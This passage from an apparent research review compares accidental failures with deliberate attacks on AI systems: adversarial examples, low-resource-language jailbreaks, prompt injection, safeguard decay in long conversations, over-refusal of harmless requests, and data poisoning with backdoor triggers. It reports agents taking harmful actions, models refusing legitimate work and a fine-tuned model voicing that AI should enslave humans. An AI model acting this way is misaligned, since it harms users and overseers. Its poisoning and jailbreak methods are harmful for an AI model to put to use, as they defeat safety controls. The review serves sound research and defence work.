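Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) offer an explanation for some of these losses in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. Suppose a model has to tell land birds from water birds, and most of the water birds in its training photos are near water. The correct answer depends only on the bird, but the background is a useful clue as long as the pattern holds.

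An attacker can change the photo only by a limited amount. If the model relies only on the bird, the attacker can concentrate all the changes there. If the model also relies on the background, the attacker has to divide the changes between the two. Adversarial training can therefore teach a model to rely more on the background, which makes it harder to attack but more likely to fail on a photo of a water bird in a forest.

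The argument works when the attacker's total change is limited. If the limit instead applies to each pixel separately, changing the background doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the bird. Relying on the background then helps only if its signal is too strong for the permitted change to overcome.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained models, ten trained with a limit on the total change to an image and ten with a limit on the change to each pixel. One test used pictures of birds pasted onto different backgrounds. When the background no longer matched the bird, all ten models with a total limit and six of the ten with a per-pixel limit lost more accuracy than ordinary models. In another test, an ordinary model lost 9.7% of its accuracy on random backgrounds, and an adversarially trained one lost 18.9%.

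The same models did relatively badly on ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects in unusual positions and settings. But on corruptions added by software, such as noise and blur, they lost about as much accuracy as expected from their results on ordinary photos. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to blur affecting the bird and the background alike, so that the background remains a useful clue. This may be why adversarial training looked better to Ford and colleagues, who tested it on corruptions.

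The trade-off isn't inevitable. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) shows mathematically that training on perturbed data can make a model *less* dependent on a misleading clue. This happens when the change to each pixel is limited and the clue matches the label only moderately often. It can also happen when the clue nearly always matches, if the real feature is easier to learn. The result comes from simple classifiers on artificial data, so it doesn't show how often this happens with photos.

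Training a classifier directly on natural changes can prepare it for them better than adversarial training does. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method in which one model learns to produce realistic variations of an image, and the classifier trains on the most damaging of them. In difficult natural conditions, these classifiers were up to 20 to 30 percentage points more accurate than leading adversarially trained ones.

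This method borrows the search for the worst case from security but applies it to changes that occur naturally. In the formula for worst-case risk, d would be a realistic change in conditions instead of a faint alteration to the pixels. Safety and security teams can therefore use the same training procedure, even though a model hardened against one kind of change may gain nothing against another. They have to decide separately which changes to include.

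### Newer models

Many of the models in these experiments are small and old. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 more recent models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It measured how often a disturbance made a model misclassify a picture it had got right. This rate fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. The two effects partly overlap because larger models tend to have more training data. The best model's rate was 10.3%.

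Zimmerli and colleagues call all of these disturbances "attacks", including the software corruptions and the ImageNet-R pictures, which Taori and colleagues had treated as a natural change. None of the disturbances came from a search for the change that would most mislead a particular model. The study is therefore good evidence that larger models cope better with many kinds of disturbance, but it doesn't show how they would cope with an attacker who adapts.

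Zimmerli and colleagues also trained classifiers on photos partly covered by coloured geometric patterns. The classifiers learned to cope with patterns of other shapes, but not with patterns in other colours. Given this result, protection against an attack with stickers seems unlikely to carry over to a natural change such as snow.

The evidence that fragility carries over is better for individual photos. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 44 classifiers and photos that other researchers had rephotographed from a screen or a print. They applied 18 software corruptions to each original photo, averaged the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct class, and marked photos with a low average as risky.

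Testing only the riskiest fifth of the photos would have found 67% of the failures in mild screen conditions and 45% of those in mild print conditions. Picking photos by the classifier's confidence in the clean original would have found 58% and 36%. Most of the predictive value disappeared when Wei and colleagues swapped the scores of photos in the same class, so the risk depended on the particular photo and not just on the kind of object in it. In the most extreme print conditions, the scores were hardly better than chance.

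This is roughly what one would expect if some photos are close to a boundary. A modest change in any of many directions would push them across it, while a severe change would push safer photos across too. But Wei and colleagues did not attack the classifiers, so their results don't show whether the risky photos are also the easiest to attack.

Models that handle both images and text have similar weaknesses. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found them highly sensitive to changes in geometry and to resampling, which happens whenever software resizes a picture. Like the JPEG case, resampling is an everyday change that few users would notice. The finding concerns corruptions, so it doesn't show whether an attacker would exploit the same weaknesses.

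### Whether an attack looks different

Someone who has the original photo can sometimes tell an attack from random noise. If the noise has a typical length of 39, an altered copy that is only 0.23 away from the original almost certainly did not come from it. A camera on the road has no original to compare with, so an engineer can't use this comparison to decide which of its images should go to the security team and which to the safety team.

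The task is much harder without the original image. Ford and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the space of images and found that an error found by an attack was no different from other errors in the slice, except that it was closer to the clean photo. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting altered images and got past all of them. They also found that properties other researchers had thought were inherent to adversarial images were not. Many of the methods missed attacks even when the attacker knew nothing about the methods.

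People may notice more in adversarial images than one would expect. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which volunteers guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they did well above chance. But guessing the label is different from recognising that someone tampered with the image.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) explains why detection has been so disappointing. A detector here is a classifier that may refuse to answer. It is robust up to a distance ε if it classifies the original photo correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right answer or refuses. Tramèr proves that one can use such a detector to build a classifier that never refuses and is robust up to ε/2.

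Suppose an attacker has moved a photo of a stop sign by at most ε/2. The new classifier works like this:

1. It runs the detector on the altered image. If the detector gives an answer, the classifier uses it.
2. If the detector refuses, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the altered one until it finds an image that the detector accepts. It then gives that image's label.

The search must succeed because the original photo is within ε/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts it. The answer must also be right, even if the search finds some other image first. That image is also within ε/2 of the altered photo, so it is within ε of the original, and at that distance the detector never gives a wrong answer.

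The same reasoning applies to messages on a noisy line, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. For images, the search would take far too long, but Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because researchers know of no way to make classifiers more robust just by giving them more computing time. A claim of an excellent detector should therefore be as surprising as a claim of an excellent classifier.

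Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One detector supposedly handled 75% of images correctly at a distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy under attack at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Such claims arose mainly because most of the researchers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, not on attackers who adapt to the detector.

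The proof doesn't cover patches such as stickers. It applies only to measures of distance in which going directly from one image to another is never longer than going through a third. The usual measure of a patch's size, the number of neighbouring pixels it changes, doesn't have this property, so a reliable detector for patches might or might not be easier to build.

Tramèr's detector also doesn't need to identify who or what altered the image. It could reject an image of a snow-covered sign as well as one with stickers, and that would be enough for the car's next decision, since the car should slow down in both cases. Determining whether the change was deliberate is an additional task, and it would be impossible from the image alone if a storm and a vandal left identical pixels.

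### What would settle the question of cause

The evidence for a common cause is good for noise and faint alterations, but not for the larger changes that matter most on the road. Researchers could get much closer to an answer by attacking the photos that Wei and colleagues used. For each photo and classifier, they could record the smallest deliberate change and the mildest natural conditions that make the classifier fail.

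A common cause would be more plausible if the photos that are easiest to attack were also the first to fail in natural conditions, especially if the classifier gave the same wrong labels in both cases. The researchers would have to account for the classifier's confidence in the clean photos, because a difficult photo may fail under any test. They could also train classifiers on data from which they had removed most of the fragile patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues did. If failures under attack became rarer but natural failures did not, those patterns would be a poor explanation for the natural failures.

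Testing stickers requires a separate experiment. Researchers could cover the same area of a sign in turn with snow, dirt, randomly placed stickers and stickers designed to fool the classifier, then compare the errors. They could use the same images to test whether a detector can pick out the designed stickers, as long as the person designing them knows how the detector works. If randomly placed stickers rarely caused the errors that designed ones did, a carmaker would learn little about sticker attacks from road tests, and its security team would have to search for the dangerous patterns itself.

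## Whether ordinary users set off the same failures as jailbreaks

Accidents and attacks are easier to compare in language models than in image classifiers, because attackers and ordinary users both type messages, sometimes the same ones. An ordinary user here means anyone who isn't trying to get round a safeguard, including a fraudster who asks outright for a fake letter.

### The same request in another language

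In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong and colleagues (2023) translated harmful English requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests in English but to nearly half when they were translated into a single rare language. About 79% of the requests got a harmful answer in at least one of several rare languages.

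The 79% is the success rate for an attacker who tries one language after another. A native Zulu speaker who made the same requests in Zulu would have run into the same weakness without trying to, though at the lower rate for a single language. A Zulu speaker in distress who asked a dangerous question would also have had less protection than an English speaker.

This gap has since mostly closed in the best models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya et al., 2026) repeated an older multilingual test on 13 models, mostly from 2025 and 2026. The models gave unsafe replies to 24.5% of prompts in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese and 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

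Three of the 13 models account for the whole average gap. They did worse in the rarer languages, by 8.8 percentage points for Mistral Large 3, 9.4 for EXAONE 3.5-7.8B and 17.4 for Llama 3.1-8B. The other ten had gaps of less than three points in either direction. Lee and colleagues list a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, although they say every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was within one point.

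*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) also found that Llama 3.1-8B gave unsafe replies to none of 75 English prompts but to 35 of 375 prompts (9.3%) in five other languages. By the rule of three, zero failures in 75 prompts is compatible with an English failure rate of up to about 4%. Another AI model classified the replies, so some of the 35 may be mislabelled.

In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores in English and across four languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four. English prompts made up a quarter of the full set, so its average in the other three languages must have been about 0.49.

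Testing only with jailbreaks can give the wrong impression of how safe ordinary users are. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues wrote requests in English and Korean, most of them disguised with role play or similar tricks. The Korean versions got less harmful answers on average. When the researchers removed the disguises and asked directly, the leading closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but the open ones were less safe in Korean than in English. This may be partly because the disguises had been designed for English and worked less well in translation. A developer who tested an open model only with translated jailbreaks could miss that people asking directly in Korean were less protected than those asking in English.

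Most of these tests also look for refusals. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that such tests miss cases where a model goes along with a user's dangerous premise. This matters especially for ordinary users, who may want reassurance about a bad idea rather than instructions.

Language can also cause errors in the opposite direction. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that a prompt received the same safety verdict across languages only 12.8% of the time. Some models let unsafe material through, while others refused harmless prompts in the less common scripts.

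The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes language gaps as weaknesses that people can exploit. That is true, but native speakers can also run into these gaps by writing in their own language, with no intent to exploit anything. This is the clearest case of a failure shared by users and attackers, because both can send identical text.

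### Long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. OpenAI was describing people in distress rather than attackers, and families have since sued AI companies over conversations of this kind.

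OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes further changes to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges gradually.

In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether models notice gradual signs of distress. They wrote a conversation of 21 user messages about everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend and cooking with leftovers, and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, none of them a crisis on its own. In one version all five signs came in the last message, while in the other the user mentioned one in passing every fifth message.

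Two mental health support workers decided how strongly a model should respond in each scenario, from gently suggesting help to setting the task aside. When they disagreed, Peart and colleagues used the less demanding answer.

| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
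| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the signs were spread out, so the models' weaker responses are hard to defend as good judgement. Despite the 3% figure for GPT-5.5, it suggested some kind of support in 71% of those conversations, though usually less firmly than the workers wanted.

Peart and colleagues scored only the last reply. A model that urged the user to see a doctor after the fourth sign, but only helped with the cooking after the fifth, would have received a low score. They also tested the models without the instructions and filters that companies add to their own apps, so the results may miss some of OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT. That and OpenAI's use of a different standard could each explain part of the gap between their results and OpenAI's 95%.

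Both versions of the conversation were equally long, so the experiment measures the effect of spreading information out, not the effect of length. On the effect of length, Peart and colleagues cite Kalinich and colleagues, who inserted suicidal statements at different points in real therapy transcripts and found that models recognised them less reliably the later they came.

Long conversations and repetition can also weaken a model's correct judgements. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that models became less committed to a sound medical answer when a user kept raising other possibilities, as worried patients often do.

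People with harmful aims can benefit from the same weakness. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models gave fewer safe replies as a user kept pursuing a harmful goal, even though the researchers did not tailor an attack to any model. Models also give way to a worried patient who keeps pushing, but it is less clear whether they do so for the same reason, because the study did not isolate the cause of the decline. The people in Peart and colleagues' scenarios were not pushing. The model failed them because it responded to the latest message without connecting it to the earlier ones, which may also be why some attackers approach a forbidden subject gradually.

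### Instructions that nobody planted

Willison (2024), in *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications*, describes a chatbot that answered questions by searching the documentation for a piece of software. When someone asked it the meaning of life, it replied as "a witty gerbil" and talked about snacks. The software's release notes contained an example prompt that told a model to pretend to be a gerbil. The search always returned the closest passage, even when the match was poor, and for this question it returned that prompt.

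The steps are the same as in a malicious prompt injection. A program retrieves some text, joins it to the user's question and sends both to the model as a single prompt. The model then follows an instruction in the retrieved text. No step depends on why somebody wrote the instruction. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes prompt injection to the lack of a reliable boundary between instructions and data, and the gerbil example has the same cause.

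In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with harmless text. They asked models to translate, summarise or otherwise process documents. Each document contained three stray remarks of the sort people leave in drafts, such as a note to revise a paragraph. A model passed only if it did the task, kept the format and ignored all three remarks.

Larger models in the Qwen3 family did worse. Without step-by-step reasoning, the pass rate fell from 66% for the smallest model to 38% for the largest. To find out why, Su and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a piece of text. They calculated

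margin = perplexity of a distracted answer ÷ perplexity of a correct answer

A high margin means the distracted answer is much less natural for the model than the correct one. The margin was 2.24 for the smallest model and 1.30 for one with 32 billion parameters. Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to treat stray remarks as real instructions. However, all the distracted answers came from the largest Qwen3 model, so the larger models in its family may have had lower margins partly because they write in a similar way.

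Models also confuse a user's own words with text the user has pasted. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) gave models a passage to edit, followed on the next line by a casual comment, such as a remark about sleeping badly. The models often worked the comment into the edited passage. A user who didn't notice could send the remark to a client.

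| Model | No marker | Markers around the pasted text | Markers and an instruction to leave out other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.0% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

An accidental injection usually produces something silly or slightly wrong. A deliberate one may exploit the same weakness, but the risk is far greater because the attacker can choose the instruction, aim it at something valuable and keep rewording it until it works.

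Models sometimes need to follow instructions in a document, so telling them to ignore all such instructions would not solve the problem. For example, a user who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the setup steps in the program's README file. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) found that agents also followed malicious instructions in these files, because they could not tell harmless intentions from hostile ones. A filter can make the opposite mistake and remove harmless instructions. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives an example in which a user wanted the ingredients from a file of recipes, and the filter removed cooking steps such as "Preheat oven" as though they were an attack.

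### Harmless requests that look like attacks

Chatbots sometimes refuse a reasonable request because it resembles a dangerous one. Röttger and colleagues' *XSTest* (2023) measures this with 250 safe prompts of ten kinds and 200 unsafe ones. A safe prompt might ask how to "kill a process", which means stopping a program, while an unsafe counterpart would use similar words about a person. Testers count how many safe prompts a model refuses. They also need the unsafe prompts, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

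XSTest may have become too easy for the best models, as *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes. Developers now publish refusal rates from their own tests. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. Most of these refusals concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. hugobowne's summary of a later Anthropic report gives rates of 0.71% for Opus 4.6 and 0.06% for Claude Mythos Preview.

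Models refuse harmless prompts much more often when the prompts are close to the limit of what is acceptable. Lee and colleagues paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject, and had writers place many of the harmless ones near that limit. Solar Open, a Korean model, refused about 19% of the harmless prompts.

These rates describe what the model itself refuses. Companies also use separate classifiers, programs that check conversations for dangerous subjects, and these can block many more requests. Anthropic has said that the safeguards on its Fable model trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that safeguards cut Claude Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%. Both figures can be right because most people rarely ask about advanced biology or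 chemistry. Safeguards meant to stop attackers therefore mainly burden a small group of users, and an average over all sessions largely hides this.

Anthropic has acknowledged this trade-off. In a statement that thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it said that making its safeguards visible to users also makes them easier to get around, so keeping them robust to jailbreaks would mean more false alarms. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic had reduced the number of false alarms by September 2026 but still expected to block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution".

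### What ordinary use almost never finds

The evidence so far suggests that ordinary users and attackers often expose the same weaknesses, but attackers also cause failures that almost nobody would come across by accident. Some attacks depend on text that a program has refined over many attempts and that no ordinary person would type. MLCommons' Resilience Gap also supports this, since models gave more unsafe replies to the same requests when testers disguised them.

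Even failures on innocent requests can be hard to find without searching for them. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer. In one example, a user asked for a new account with limited access. The agent changed a security setting for the whole machine, which made every account easier to break into. Nobody had attacked the agent, and the request was reasonable, if slightly ambiguous.

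To find more cases like this, Jones, Zhang and colleagues had AI models repeatedly reword ordinary tasks based on what the agent did, while keeping each task realistic and harmless. They got Claude 4.5 Haiku to do something harmful in up to 72.5% of the operating-system scenarios they tried. An ordinary user is much less likely to meet such a failure, because the search selected scenarios that looked likely to produce harm and kept trying after unsuccessful attempts. The researchers describe these behaviours as rare and difficult to catch in natural use.

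Still, any user could type the final wording, and many of the successful versions also worked on other agents. The search method came from attack research, but the failures it found count as safety failures under any definition based on intent. Without such a search, a developer might learn about them only from a customer whose computer was no longer secure.

The case for treating the two problems separately is stronger for defences. Anthropic found the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5 extremely difficult to break, but also reported that some of the model's replies to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse. Changes to the chatbot's standing instructions largely fixed this. A classifier that detects hacking doesn't help a user in distress, however well it resists attack. Similarly, Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, was Anthropic's most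 robust model yet on one test of prompt injection, but gave undesirable answers to plain harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

Markers around pasted text have the opposite limitation. They greatly reduced confusion in Panthi and colleagues' experiment, where the confusion was accidental. But according to the survey of language model vulnerabilities, such markers do not create "a hard security boundary", and an attacker has good reason to look for wording that gets past them.

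Some defences may help with both ordinary use and deliberate attack. *ASIDE* (2025) changed the design of language models so that they could better distinguish instructions from data, which also made them more resistant to prompt injection. Su and colleagues trained a small model to ignore stray remarks, which raised its pass rate from 54% to 66% when the instruction and the document came in one message. They measured the improvement only on harmless remarks, so an attacker might still get through as easily as before.

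### What logs of real use would have to show

Researchers wrote or searched for nearly all of these test conversations. The conversations show that ordinary users can set off the same failures as attackers, but not how often this happens.

Public chat logs help only a little in measuring how often ordinary users set off these failures. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and picked out some in which the first reply was acceptable and a later one was not. These show that such conversations happen, but we can't estimate how common they are from examples selected for that pattern. Panthi and colleagues searched WildChat and another public collection for messages that combined a request with pasted text, and found more than 20,000 likely examples. They could not work out how often models mishandle such messages, because the logs do not record which words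 the user typed and which were pasted.

A company with complete logs could do better. It would need a random sample of all conversations, including those that no filter had flagged, and a record of the language, the model version, the active safeguards and the source of each piece of text. Reviewers would have to judge what each user was trying to do before seeing whether the safeguard failed. Otherwise they might assume that anyone who got a harmful answer had been looking for one.

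The company could then replay the failures, changing one thing each time. It could translate a Swahili conversation into English, gather hints from twenty messages into one, or mark which text came from a document. If the failure disappeared, the feature it had changed would be a likely cause. It could also make the same changes to known jailbreaks and see whether the jailbreaks stopped working too.

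The company could also test for a shared cause by training a model to handle ordinary Swahili requests better, without showing it any attacks. If Swahili jailbreaks then succeeded less often, the ordinary failures and the jailbreaks probably had a common cause. If the jailbreaks worked as well as before, attackers were probably relying on something that ordinary Swahili speakers never encounter.

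Measuring very rare failures would require enormous samples, but companies already sort conversations on a large scale. Peart and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. OpenAI had to find such conversations to make that estimate, so it could also publish how often ChatGPT's replies in them fell short, and whether this happened more often in long conversations or in languages other than English.

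## Whether poisoned data can be told from bad data

An attacker can also sabotage a model before anyone uses it by corrupting the data it learns from. Poisoning is deliberate by definition, so a label that an annotator got wrong by accident is an ordinary error, even if a saboteur would have chosen the same label. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also separates poisoning from errors. A developer with a faulty model might therefore want to know whether the bad data was poisoned or simply mistaken.

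### What training registers

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, give a formula for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. The procedure looks for the change Δ in the model's weights θ that minimises

Σ −log p(a | s, u; θ + Δ)

Here s is the model's standing instructions, u is a user's message, and a is the answer in the training example. The probability that the changed model gives this answer is p, and Σ adds up the results for all the examples. No term represents who wrote an answer or why, so an author's purpose can affect the model only if it shows in the text.

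A few examples can change a model considerably if it initially gives their answers a low probability. An answer with a probability of 99% adds about 0.01 to the loss, the total that training tries to reduce, while one with a probability of 0.1% adds about 6.9. Making the unusual answer more probable can therefore reduce the loss far more than fitting one more ordinary example. Ordinary examples also do little to cancel an unusual one unless they cover the same situation. If a phrase appears only in a saboteur's examples, no other example shows the model what should follow it.

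### Four causes of one mistake

If a driverless car's classifier reads every stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign, several things could have gone wrong with the training photos.

| Cause | What happened | Did anyone want the car to fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Label error | Software swapped two labels in a batch from a town that puts yellow stickers on its stop signs | No |
| Biased collection | Nearly all the photos with yellow stickers happened to show speed-limit signs | No |
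| Vandalised web page | A prankster swapped the captions on a photo site that the developer copied | No, the prank was on the site |
| Planted documents | An attacker uploaded photos of stop signs with stickers, labelled as speed-limit signs | Yes |

Someone who rechecked the labels would find the mistake but would not learn whether a software error, a prank or an attack had caused it. Rechecking would not help with the biased collection, because every label in it is correct.

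Poisoned data can also have correct labels. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photos in ImageNet. The photos still showed cats, but the hat became a backdoor trigger, making a classifier trained on the photos more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else.

Khaddaj and colleagues also found a trigger in the original photos. Adding a tennis ball to another picture could make a classifier label it "tennis ball", and other researchers had found that antlers can make one answer "deer". Like the fragile patterns that classifiers learn from ordinary photos, these triggers can arise without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

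They chose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, and defined strength as

strength = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) measures how strongly a model favours the labelled answer on images with the feature, after training on k other images that have it. One more photo with a planted red square might change the model's answers a lot, while one more photo with some sky in it would change them very little.

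Khaddaj and colleagues' algorithm removes the training examples that contain the strongest feature, and it worked against a range of standard attacks. But it doesn't determine whether an attacker planted that feature, so if a natural feature were stronger than the planted one, it would remove the examples containing the natural feature instead. The researchers accept this because the natural feature would make a more effective backdoor.

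Language models have learned nonsense from both accidental errors and deliberately planted text. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to scans of two papers from the 1950s, which had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Decades later the term appeared in Iranian papers, apparently through mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. GPT-2 did not use the term to complete snippets of the original papers, but GPT-3 consistently did, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

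Even this accident may have involved some dishonesty. Retraction Watch (2025) connects the term with suspected paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent research papers. A paper mill means to deceive journals rather than language models, so it resembles the vandal who sprays a road sign without thinking about driverless cars.

Nobody planted the microscopy term, but a research team did plant a made-up disease, bixonimania, to see whether AI would fall for it. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*, the team posted two blog posts and two fake papers about it in early 2024. Chatbots then described the disease as real, though they may have found the papers through web searches rather than in their training data. A developer could not have told from the chatbots' answers alone that someone had planted the disease.

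### Why 250 documents can be enough

Earlier research on poisoning usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Large models would then be hard to poison, because they train on far more text and the attacker would need to supply more of it. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

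Souly and colleagues wanted each model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens, the words and word fragments a model processes. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

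The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Training used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
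| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The last column assumes documents of 1,680 tokens, the average in the experiment. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the data would have to write about 22 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest. An attacker who needs 250 documents whatever the model's size does the same work for both, and a larger dataset offers more places to put them. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one common training dataset.

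A developer can therefore learn little about the risk of attack from the percentage of bad data alone. The largest model's data was more than 99.999% clean. The percentage is more informative about accidents, because ordinary errors tend to differ and rarely teach a model the same thing, as an attacker can make all 250 documents do. But copying can also repeat an accidental error many times, as when one scanning error spreads through the scientific literature.

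The number of poisoned documents needed may stay nearly constant because larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets any dilution of the poison by additional clean text. The number still depends on how training presents the documents. In a separate experiment on switching from English to German, models needed more poisoned examples when many of them came in the same batch.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when they included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor.

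These results do not show that 250 web pages could sabotage a commercial chatbot. The largest model was small by commercial standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

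### Weaker refusals after harmless training

A model can also lose its safeguards without an attacker. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on several kinds of data, then gave the models 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the replies, and the table shows how often they received the worst possible score before and after fine-tuning.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
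|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 examples that teach obedience, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ partly because the models had different standing instructions in each test. Deliberate attacks did much more damage with far fewer examples, but a business that fine-tuned its chatbot on Alpaca would also have made it much less safe, perhaps without noticing.

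Inspecting the data would not always expose an attacker. None of the moderation systems that Qi, Zeng and colleagues tried flagged the ten examples about obedience. The researchers also point out that an attacker could look for entirely harmless datasets that happen to weaken a model's refusals. An honest customer and a saboteur might then upload the same file for different reasons.

Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped in both cases. Adding 100 to 100 harmful examples reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, and adding 500 to Alpaca reduced it from 31.8% to 19.7%. But refusals can also hide an attack. Qi, Zeng and colleagues combined 100 refusals with 100 harmful examples that contained three "magic words". The resulting model had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on ordinary requests and 63.3% on requests that included those words, so a safety test without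 them would probably have missed the backdoor.

### Broad misbehaviour from a narrow flaw

Training data with one narrow flaw can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. According to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as the suggestion that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

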